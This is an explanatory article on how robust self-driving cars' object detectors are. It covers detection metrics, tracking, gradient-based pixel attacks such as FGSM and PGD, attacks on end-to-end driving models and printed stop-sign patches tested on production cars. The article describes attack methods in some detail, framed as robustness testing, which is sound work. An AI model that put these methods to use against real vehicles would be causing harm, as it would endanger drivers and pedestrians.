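# Robustness of object detection in self-driving cars to small input changes and missing context

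## How a self-driving car turns images into braking decisions

Object detection is the task of finding the objects in a camera image or other sensor reading and labelling each one, for example as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Self-driving cars rely on it because their software mostly brakes for objects it has already detected. A detector, the model that does this task, is robust if it keeps finding the same objects when its input changes but the scene does not, for instance when someone sticks tape on a road sign or low sun hits the lens. Engineers call such a change a perturbation. Robust detection alone does not make a car safe. The car also needs context, which is information beyond the look of any single object, such as a school gate, a row of parked vans or the time of day. Without it, a car can detect everything in view and still drive too fast past a place where children are likely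 to run out.

How much a missed object matters depends partly on who is driving. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Under its *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a person who has switched on driver support features is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. From Level 3 upwards, the features perform the complete driving task, and SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls them an automated driving system (ADS). Level 3 still needs someone ready to take over on request, but Levels 4 and 5 do not. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is driver assistance, so the driver has to watch the road throughout, however much of the trip it handles. A Waymo robotaxi is an ADS with an empty driver's seat. If the Tesla's detector misses a pedestrian, the driver may still catch the error, whereas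 the robotaxi has no driver to do so.

### From sensor to brake

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical self-driving design as a chain of separately engineered modules. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb some way ahead of the car. First, cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Many systems use sensor fusion, which combines data from all three into one estimate of the scene, either before or after detection. The detector marks the woman with a box, the class "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Because a single box doesn't show how she has moved, a tracker links her boxes from successive frames into one object with a position and a velocity. A prediction module then forecasts where she will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and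 a speed that keep clear of her, and the control layer turns that choice into brake pressure.

Autoware and Apollo, two widely used driving platforms, keep detection, tracking and prediction in separate submodules, according to *To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of perception software. This makes testing easier because, when the car fails to stop for a person, a tester can check what each submodule passed to the next and find where the person was lost. A drawback, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that engineers may tune the perception modules for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

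Several companies therefore train the whole chain "end-to-end", as one network. The network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering and pedal commands, and training adjusts everything in between to improve the driving rather than the bounding boxes. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. But "end-to-end" covers quite different designs. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) separates monolithic networks, which have no intermediate tasks, from networks that keep recognisable modules and train them jointly. Waymo's design is of the second kind, judging by the company's own description in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo trains the whole model together, but the model still outputs explicit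 objects, and a separate onboard layer checks its proposed trajectories.

Companies disagree about how much of this structure a car needs. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, August 2026), a Waymo vice president said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting otherwise, and Axios noted that the industry-wide standards Waymo wants would also suit Waymo, which has a head start. A tester can apply the usual detection measures to a network that outputs objects, but if the network outputs only a path, the tester has to infer from the car's behaviour whether it detected the woman at all.

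### What a detector reports, and how testers score it

A detector's raw output is a long list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks the boxes, but a score of 0.8 need not mean that the box is right 80% of the time. Most detectors also produce several boxes for the same person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others of that class that overlap it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the highest-scoring box left. In a crowd, if a child stands half in front of an adult, their boxes may overlap so much that this step deletes the child's box as a duplicate. Some newer detectors learn to output one box per object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression.

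The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

Suppose the true box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A predicted box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left, shares 3,000 pixels with it, and together they cover 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.6. If the predicted box is another 10 pixels to the left, the IoU falls to 2,000 ÷ 6,000, or 0.33. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule that accepts a detection at an IoU of 0.5 or more. Under this rule, the first box is a correct detection, but the second is a false detection and the person counts as missed, although a car might well have braked for either box.

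Once the boxes have gone through this matching, the rest is counting. The miss rate is the number of people without a matching box divided by the number of people. Recall is the complement, the share found. Precision is the share of boxes that match a real person. All of these depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a detection. Here is an invented case with ten pedestrians on a street:

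| | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 7 | 9 |
| Pedestrians missed | 3 | 1 |
| False boxes | 1 | 4 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 10% |
| Precision | 88% | 69% |

With the lower threshold, the detector finds two people it had missed, but it also mistakes three more things for people, for example a poster, a reflection in a shop window and the shadow of a bin. If one of these appears to be in the car's lane, the car brakes when nobody is there. The driver behind may not be ready for this false braking.

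Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. The tester lowers the threshold step by step and plots precision against recall; the two columns above would give the points (0.7, 0.88) and (0.9, 0.69). *Panoptic Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2024) defines average precision as the area under this curve. Detectors are usually ranked by its mean over the object classes. But a car runs its detector at one particular threshold, and a detector with higher average precision can perform worse at that threshold.

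The threshold has a large effect on real data too. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose model, missed 5.9% of them with the threshold at zero, 19.8% at 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. The miss rate of Cascade R-CNN, in a version trained on pedestrian images, rose only from 1.2% to 10.8% over the same range. So a miss rate means little without the threshold. A very low miss rate at threshold zero is also not enough to show that a detector is good, because the miss rate doesn't count false boxes.

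Another weakness of these scores is that they weigh every miss equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They instead score each error by the effort it would demand of the vehicle. For a missed object, this is the hardest braking needed at any moment of the miss, and for a phantom it is the total speed lost while the phantom lasts. One phantom in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, lasted 19 seconds and never required hard braking, but the lost speed added up to 7.2 metres per second, about 26 km/h.

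Their comparison of detection systems shows the same trade-off as the invented street example. On cars in nuScenes, a lidar-only system produced 3,252 misses and 36,239 phantoms, while one that combines lidar and cameras produced 3,865 misses and 3,440 phantoms. Both used a threshold of 0.1, which is not equally strict for two differently calibrated detectors, so some of the gap may come from the threshold rather than the design.

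Across two datasets, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The share above the thresholds probably overstates the danger, because their collision filter doesn't use lanes or a map, and about 90% of the "critical" missed cars in nuScenes were off the test vehicle's path. They recommend using the scores to pick out failures that deserve a closer look, and say the scores do not replace testing the whole car.

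### Why one missed frame need not mean a crash

Detection scores evaluate each frame separately, but a self-driving car tracks objects across frames. If the detector misses a person in one frame, the tracker estimates their new position from their last velocity and looks for a new detection nearby. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, describe the usual rule, in which the tracker starts tracking an object after H consecutive detections and drops it only after R consecutive misses. They took H = 4 and R = 6 from Apollo, and H = 3 and R = 5 from Autoware. If a detector misses a person in 30% of frames, and each frame is independent of the last, the chance that it misses them in all six frames of any given run is 0.3⁶, or about 7 in 10,000. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) used a setup that dropped an object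 only after 60 consecutive misses, so even an attack that worked on 98% of frames could not reliably erase it.

That calculation depends heavily on misses being independent from frame to frame. Random noise in the image may cause an occasional miss, but a sticker, a fog bank or an unusual posture is present in every frame, so the misses occur in consecutive frames. The same rule also delays the first response. A child who appears from behind a van has no track yet, and with a 30% miss rate the detector finds the child in all of the first four frames only 24% of the time.

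Engineers distinguish a model-level failure, an error in the detector's output, from a system-level failure, in which the whole vehicle does the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues compared the two for stop signs. They printed signs with attack patterns from earlier papers, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and used the detection rates to simulate a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The most effective pattern had a 71% success rate against the detector, but the simulated car stopped in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The patterns worked best at long range, and the detector picked up the sign again before the car had to brake.

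In simulations from 2023, when the patterns used to fool the detector were redesigned around the distances that matter for braking, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average. A T-shirt pattern from an earlier paper led to a collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of runs in its original form and about 82% after the redesign. These results come from ten runs per setting and detectors that are now old. The simulation also dropped detections at random, frame by frame, so it may have understated the long gaps that a constant cause would produce. Commercial cars differ from the simulated one because many of their sign-recognition systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found. Testers need to measure both the detector and the vehicle, because results for one don't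 reliably predict results for the other.

### One street, two failures

A small change to the input can make a detector miss a clearly visible object. Suppose someone puts a few strips of tape on a stop sign. Any driver could still read it, but the detector's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.2 in frame after frame. The system discards the detections because they fall below its threshold, and the car drives through the junction without stopping. The same failure could happen by accident, for example if glare falls on a girl standing in plain view.

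On Tuesday, at 8:40 on a school morning, the tape is gone and the light is good. The detector finds the sign, the van and two adults on the pavement, all with high confidence. The girl is behind the van, hidden from the car's cameras and lidar. The car passes the van at the speed limit and she steps out. The detections were all correct, so making the detector more robust to tape or glare would not have helped. The van, the school and the time together made a hidden child likely, but the system did not take them into account.

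On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document with which the US road-safety regulator opened its investigation. The crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that its system had detected the child and slowed (The Washington Times, 2026), braking hard from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact (TechSpot). On that account the detector worked. NHTSA was investigating whether the car had shown appropriate caution, given the school and the young pedestrians around it. The agency had reached no finding at that point, and 17 mph is not fast, so the crash may have been a failure to account for context, or one that a careful driver would also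 have had.

The two failures call for different tests, but their remedies overlap. For example, passing the van slowly also gives the car's tracker more frames in which to pick up the girl. Someone who has to vouch for such a car would start by choosing which changes to test, both hostile and natural. They would then measure how those changes affect the detector, and how often it misses children and half-hidden people even without them. The next step is to repair the system by hardening the detector in training, checking its output against other sensors, earlier frames and maps, letting the system use some context, and limiting speed where the view is blocked. The body of evidence is ready to judge only after these steps. Hostile changes are a good starting point because the tester can search directly for the smallest one that makes the detector fail.

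## Finding the smallest image change that defeats a detector

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model err. The most direct way to make one is to alter the pixel values of a recorded camera frame and run the detector on the result. Because no printer, lens or weather affects the altered image, the tester can measure how small a change can make the detector miss a pedestrian it had found with 90% confidence. For ordinary detectors, a change too faint for most people to notice is often enough.

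### Why tiny changes work

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A slight change to one value barely alters the sum. But an attacker can change every value at once, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, so that every change pushes the sum down. If there are n values, the average size of a weight is m and each value moves by ε, then:

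change in score = ε × m × n

A 1280 by 720 colour image has three values per pixel, or about 2.76 million values. Suppose a linear detector gives a pedestrian a score of 2.2, which the usual formula, confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)), converts to 90%. Suppose also that the average weight is 0.00015 and that each value moves by 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The score then falls by 2/255 × 0.00015 × 2.76 million, or about 3.25, to −1.05. Confidence drops to 26%, so a system with a 30% threshold discards the pedestrian.

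Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score. Some of its changes raise the score and others lower it, so they nearly cancel out. The typical net effect grows only with the square root of n and is about 0.002 in this example. The chosen change has more than 1,600 times that effect, although it moves no pixel value any further. A detector can therefore pass every test with grainy footage and still be defeated by a very small change chosen to fool it.

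The argument is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the harmful direction. A real detector has no fixed weight for each pixel. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would affect the output, but the gradient changes with the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks are close enough to linear that this does not matter much.

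*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this linear explanation as generally accepted. Later measurements fit it less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, and found that they were less linear in that direction than in a random one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) even found harmful changes that pointed partly against the gradient. The linear argument shows how millions of faint changes can add up, but it is a poor way to predict where a real network fails.

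Another explanation is that the model has learned to rely on fragile patterns. Training reinforces any pattern that helps predict the label, including faint ones that people don't use. Suppose a fine texture along the edges of clothing tends to appear with pedestrians in the training images. A detector that relies on this texture will do well on new images from the same source, because the texture is predictive there too. But a change of 2/255 can erase the texture or replace it with one more typical of tarmac, while the person's outline stays as clear as before. If this explanation is right, more training images of the same kind would not help much, because the texture would be just as predictive in them. It would also explain why a change made for one model sometimes causes errors in another, since both may have learned the same texture. The two explanations are compatible, and a tester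 can run the search without knowing which matters more.

### Searching within a budget

The tester first sets a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the test allows. Mądry and colleagues then treat the attack as an optimisation problem with a constraint:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with every value of δ between −ε and +ε

Here x is the original frame, y is the correct answer, δ is the change and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. Engineers train the model by adjusting its weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves those weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

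The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This would be the best possible change if the model were linear. Since it isn't, a direction that raises the loss at the start of such a long step may no longer raise it by the end.

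Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step takes a value outside the budget, the projection moves it back to the nearest allowed value. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) used a budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255. A pixel value that started at 100 could therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108, and if a step took it to 110, the projection would move it back to 108.

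PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and different starting points can lead to different changes. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The changes it found were far apart but raised the loss by similar amounts, which suggests that a few restarts are usually enough. The images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs, though, and Mądry and colleagues say nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst case.

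A search like this looks for a failure within a given budget, so to find the smallest harmful change, the tester repeats it with smaller and smaller budgets. If the search makes the detector miss the pedestrian at 2/255 but finds nothing at 1/255, then 2/255 is only an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, because the search may have overlooked a harmful change at 1/255 or below.

### What an attack on a detector can change

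A detector is harder to attack than an image classifier because it considers hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes per image, whereas a classifier gives one answer. If an attack suppresses only the best box around a pedestrian, a neighbouring box that non-maximum suppression would have deleted can take its place. The attack therefore has to suppress all the plausible boxes together.

On the other hand, a detector can go wrong in more ways. Its training loss typically has separate parts for whether an object is present, what class it belongs to and where its box lies, and an attack can target any of them:

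| Part of the output under attack | Result | Possible effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a real object | A pedestrian disappears | It doesn't brake |
| Class | A pedestrian becomes a traffic cone | It expects her to stay still |
| Box position | Her box moves from the lane to the pavement | It passes too close |
| Presence in an empty area | A pedestrian appears in a clear lane | It brakes for nothing |

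In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) carried out one of the first systematic attacks on detectors. For each candidate box, they chose a wrong class at random and subtracted its score from the correct class's score. They then altered the image in up to 150 steps to lower the sum of these differences over all the boxes. While preparing the attack, they also loosened the detector's duplicate filter, which raised the number of candidate boxes from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. Otherwise the altered image could have produced new boxes that the attack did not cover.

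Xie and colleagues' perturbation reduced the mean average precision of the strongest of their four target detectors, a version of Faster R-CNN, from 72.07 to 3.36 on a scale of 0 to 100. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbation, the detector scored 71.97, which shows that the harm came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size.

These detectors are long out of date, but the study illustrates a lasting problem with mean average precision, which counts a mislabeled person as a miss even though a car might still brake for them. Xie and colleagues designed their attack mainly to relabel objects, so a score of 3.36 does not mean that nearly all objects went undetected. A tester who cares about braking should count undetected objects, wrong labels, shifted boxes and phantom objects separately.

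### Choosing what the attacker may do

Most digital tests limit how much each pixel value can change, which makes the search simple but is a crude measure of what people notice. For example, a change of 8/255 is easier to see in a clear sky than in a hedge. Most drivers wouldn't notice if the whole picture moved sideways by one pixel, but that shift exceeds the limit at every sharp edge. Other tests cap the total size of the change, which lets a few pixels change a lot, or confine it to one area, as a printed patch would. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that ordinary image files discard differences smaller than 1/255, so a model's output shouldn't depend on them. This makes 1/255 a natural starting point for tests. Plotting the miss rate at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 is more useful than reporting it at only one of these limits.

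The tester also has to decide how much the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attack does not. According to *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), many deployed detectors return only their scores. An attacker can still test many altered images and compare the outputs. The attack in *Out-of-the-box* (2025) can work from the scores or the detector's final decisions alone.

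Another black-box method is to prepare the change on a similar model and hope that it transfers, or also works on the target. In 2017, transfer depended heavily on the design of the two models. Xie and colleagues found that a change made for one detector cut the score of another with the same architecture but more training data from 61.07 to 22.15. Against a detector with a different internal network, it cut the score only from 69.14 to 66.01. Jayasundara and colleagues found much stronger transfer between two newer designs, DETR and DINO. A change made on DETR lowered DINO's score from 49.2 to 12.19, while a direct attack lowered it to 4.18. Both detectors use the same kind of network for their first stage of image processing, so this result doesn't show that a change would transfer as well to an unrelated design.

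White-box access is the sensible choice for a company testing its own detector. Keeping the model secret may slow an attacker, but it doesn't make the smallest change that defeats the detector any larger. Black-box tests help estimate what an outsider could do, and they may be the only option for a carmaker that buys a detector without access to its internals.

The search can produce a separate change for each image or one universal change that works on many. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026), PGD took between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds per frame on fast graphics hardware, too slow for live video from a car's camera, which produces many frames a second. A universal change needs no calculation during the drive. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes early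 universal changes that made segmentation models miss pedestrians in road scenes, including scenes not used in the search. Segmentation models label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A universal change has to work on many scenes, so it generally needs a larger budget than a change made for one frame, and the single-frame search therefore gives the stricter measure of margin.

### How a weak search misleads

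An attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the search was poor, and the tester can't tell which from the score alone. Jayasundara and colleagues show how much the search can matter. They studied detectors built on transformers, networks in which a mechanism called "attention" sets how much information each part of the image takes from every other part. Their attacks targeted this attention, whereas most earlier ones tried to spoil the detector's output. One way they did this was to spread the attention evenly across the image, so that every location on a pedestrian received the same average of the whole scene.

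They ran their attack on 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and compared it with published results for older attacks, including EBAD, OATB and AFOG. The table gives the mean average precision that each one left for the detector DETR-R50:

| Change to the image | Budget | Steps | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.1 |
| Random noise | 8/255 | – | 39.9 |
| EBAD | 10/255 | 10 | 34.9 |
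| OATB | 20/255 | 20 | 26.6 |
| Attention attack, aimed at the final attention weights | 8/255 | 10 | 7.96 |
| AFOG | 8/255 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Attention attack, aimed at the raw values behind those weights | 8/255 | 10 | 0.97 |

A tester who had tried only random noise and EBAD would have concluded that the detector keeps more than 80% of its score under attack. The two attention rows use the same method, budget and number of steps, and differ only in where in the network the search measures its success. The final weights pass only a weak gradient back to the image, so the search has little to follow and the detector looks eight times better.

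The attention attack did more damage with a budget of 2/255 than AFOG did with four times that budget, 8/255. Larger models were only slightly more robust. The largest of the eight detectors in the study has over a billion parameters, and its score still fell from 62.1 to 11.56.

No attack was the strongest against every detector. AFOG did slightly more damage than the new attack to one of the eight detectors, and the best way of corrupting attention differed between DETR and DINO. A careful tester therefore runs several attacks on each image and keeps the worst result. It also helps to check that extra steps and restarts no longer make the result worse, and to try a very large budget, because the search is probably broken if that doesn't defeat the detector completely.

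### Attacks on end-to-end driving models

The search works in much the same way on an end-to-end model that outputs only a path, but its loss measures damage to the path or to the features the model uses to produce it. Zeng and colleagues attacked two such models in 2026. TransFuser combines camera and lidar data, while SimLingo passes camera images through a language model that chooses the driving actions. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the new path led to a collision, left the road or strayed too far from the lane.

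On single frames from SimLingo's daytime data, FGSM succeeded 79% of the time and PGD 95%. PGD moved the planned path by an average of 6.8 metres, compared with 2.6 for FGSM, so FGSM's one-step search again understated the weakness. Both left visible marks on the images. Zeng and colleagues' own method uses an image generator to produce more natural-looking changes. It succeeded 87% of the time, and its changes were much harder to see.

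Image changes made on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser only 3% to 13% of the time, but changes made on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 45% to 51% of the time. All six methods fell within the second range, although their strength in direct attacks varied widely. SimLingo may react badly to any disturbed image, and a random-noise control would help test this.

Tests on single frames can't show whether the car recovers, so Zeng and colleagues also let SimLingo drive ten routes in the CARLA simulator and altered one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed every route with no collisions. With PGD, it completed 23% of the route on average and had 2.4 collisions per route. An attack that only recoloured the image, one of the weakest on single frames, cut completion to zero but caused no collisions because the car never moved. Route completion alone is therefore a poor measure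 of danger, since a car that never starts scores worse than one that crashes halfway.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that needs no access to the driving model. It adds faint traces of invented objects to the camera images, changing each pixel value by at most 4 or 8 brightness steps. They ran it on Transfuser and on Interfuser, a similar model with an added safety controller, and left the lidar data untouched. The driving score, out of 100, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation.

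| Frames altered | Transfuser, limit 4 | Transfuser, limit 8 | Interfuser, limit 4 | Interfuser, limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 74 | 74 |
| Every frame | 23 | 5 | 70 | 50 |
| Every 4th | 1 | 22 | 70 | 35 |
| Every 11th | 60 | 60 | 42 | 42 |

Transfuser unexpectedly did worst with the smaller limit and only a quarter of the frames altered, probably because each figure comes from a single drive along one 1,130-metre route. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a score of 60 means one such crash, which a small difference in timing could have prevented. Even Interfuser's score without an attack reflects a timeout after 74% of the route. The results show that faint changes to the camera images can cause crashes even when the lidar is working, but one drive per figure isn't enough to rank the two models or show how the danger grows with the budget.

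### The objection that nobody can edit the pixels

The main objection to all these tests is that an attacker at the kerb can't directly edit the images from a moving car's camera. An attacker who had broken into the car's computer deeply enough to alter every frame could probably do more harm in other ways, such as by sending false commands to the brakes.

An attacker can disturb the image from outside with sound waves, which can upset the motion sensors that stabilise a camera and so blur the picture, or with electromagnetic interference, which can leave coloured strips across it. Sahu and colleagues simulated both. With blur on every frame, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.13. With the most severe strips on every frame, Transfuser stopped almost immediately, but with the same strips on every fourth frame it finished the route without a violation. These disturbances are plainly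 visible and much cruder than a PGD perturbation, because they don't let an attacker set millions of pixel values one by one. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that producing very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns would be difficult.

The objection is largely right about what criminals are likely to do, but it has less force against using the tests to measure the detector. A digital attack measures the worst-case margin, which is how far an image can move in the most harmful direction before the detector fails. Suppose one software version misses a pedestrian at a change of 1/255, and the next still detects her at changes up to 6/255 under the same searches. The first version certainly had almost no margin on that frame, and the second has probably gained some. Engineers can use these measurements to catch an update that makes the detector more fragile, or to choose the frames that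 most need testing on a real road.

The margin doesn't measure how often the detector will fail in traffic. When Xie and colleagues shuffled their perturbation, it became almost harmless, so ordinary sensor noise is very unlikely to form a harmful pattern by chance. A tester can't convert a failure at 2/255 into a number of missed pedestrians per million kilometres. A wide margin against faint pixel changes also doesn't guarantee that the detector will withstand fog or a printed patch, both of which can change the image by far more than 8/255.

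## Testing stickers and printed patches on the road

Someone who can't edit a car's camera images can still change what the camera sees, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign or wearing a shirt with a printed pattern. An adversarial patch is a printed or projected pattern that covers one area of the scene and misleads a detector. Anyone with a printer can put one up, which makes it far more practical than a pixel attack. But its maker can't control the car's distance, its speed or the lighting, and a pattern that works on a computer often fails on the street.

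### What a printed pattern has to survive

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the main obstacles to altering a real sign so that a classifier misreads it. The distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches the sign, and the light and weather differ from day to day. The attacker can alter the sign but not the background. Printers can't reproduce every colour exactly, and cameras don't register very faint changes, so a printed 2/255 perturbation would not show up in the camera image. A physical pattern has to be visible, although it can pass for graffiti.

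Distance alone removes a lot of detail. Suppose a stop sign 76 cm wide spans 100 pixels at 10 metres. A 2 cm stripe on it is then between two and three pixels wide. At 40 metres the sign spans only 25 pixels, and the stripe is narrower than one pixel, so it blends into its surroundings. Motion blur has a similar effect at close range.

The standard remedy is to search for one pattern that works across many views. Eykholt and colleagues' method, called RP2, minimises the sum of three terms:

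λ × (size of the pattern) + (printing penalty) + (average loss over all views)

The first term keeps the pattern small, and λ sets its weight. The second penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The third is low when the model gives the label that the attacker wants, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. The views include photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, and copies that the software has cropped, brightened or distorted. In each view, the software warps the pattern the same way it warps the sign.

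The search follows gradients, as a pixel attack does. Because it averages over all the views, a fine detail that helps in only one view has little influence, and coarse shapes that help in most views survive. Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favoured changing few pixels, then put the stickers where the changes had concentrated.

However, a pattern with a high average success rate can still fail completely between 5 and 10 metres. Whether that failure keeps the car safe depends on how the car responds to a brief correct detection.

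### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any printed pattern could fool a detector on a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that the threat was probably small. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to defeat the detector YOLO, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which corresponds to a few metres for a full-sized sign. At the shorter distance, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those altered with a multi-step attack. At the longer distance, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only over a small range of distances.

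The experiment was weaker than that conclusion suggests. The detector found only 28% of normal signs, so there were few correct detections for an attack to prevent. The patterns also came from searches on single images, with no simulated views. Greater distance didn't always weaken an attack either. One pattern made for a sign classifier caused more errors at 1.5 metres than at 0.5, probably because it was coarser.

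Eykholt and colleagues optimised black and white stickers over many views and put them on a real stop sign. They tested a small classifier trained to tell 17 types of US road sign apart. From 15 fixed positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, it classified the sign as "speed limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove at up to 20 mph. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

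But the researchers cropped each image to the sign by hand, so this classifier never had to find it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones.

They gave several reasons. A detector draws its own box and rarely centres it perfectly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. Tight cropping and resizing remove much of the effect of distance and angle, which makes the attack easier. The classifier also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which fewer changes can cause an error, and those images left out the sign's surroundings. Eykholt and colleagues' results partly support the point about cropping. When they cropped the images more loosely, the share classified as the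 attacker's chosen sign fell to an average of 70%, although the classifier was still wrong 90% of the time.

Lu and colleagues were right that a classifier is a poor stand-in for a detector. But they tested detectors on stickers designed to fool classifiers, so their results show that those stickers didn't transfer and provide little evidence about stickers designed for detectors. They acknowledged that detectors might also be vulnerable, but said nobody had yet shown this.

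Two months later, three of the same researchers showed otherwise in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their patterns fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including as physical objects, although the changes had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also extended RP2 to YOLO. By the end of the year, the claim that physical patterns couldn't fool a detector had been disproved. These results didn't refute Lu and colleagues' more useful argument that success against one component doesn't show what the whole system will do.

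### Thirty attack combinations on four production cars

Most later studies still tested research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at a security conference in February 2025, is the broadest test on cars that people can buy. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't name the four, but say they are among these five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson. Two of the four cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, so the researchers had five functions to attack.

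The researchers chose the three published sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: a 2018 version of RP2 for detectors, SIB from 2019 and FTE from 2022. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original teams. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the models first targeted, so poor copying is unlikely to explain later failures. The researchers had no access to the cars' own software, so they made each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They ran each of the 30 combinations of three attacks, two surrogates and five functions three times.

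The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and approached it at 5 mph, the car park's speed limit. An attack counted as a success if the dashboard failed to show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it.

| Function | Combinations tried | Combinations that hid the sign | Does the car remember signs? |
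|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

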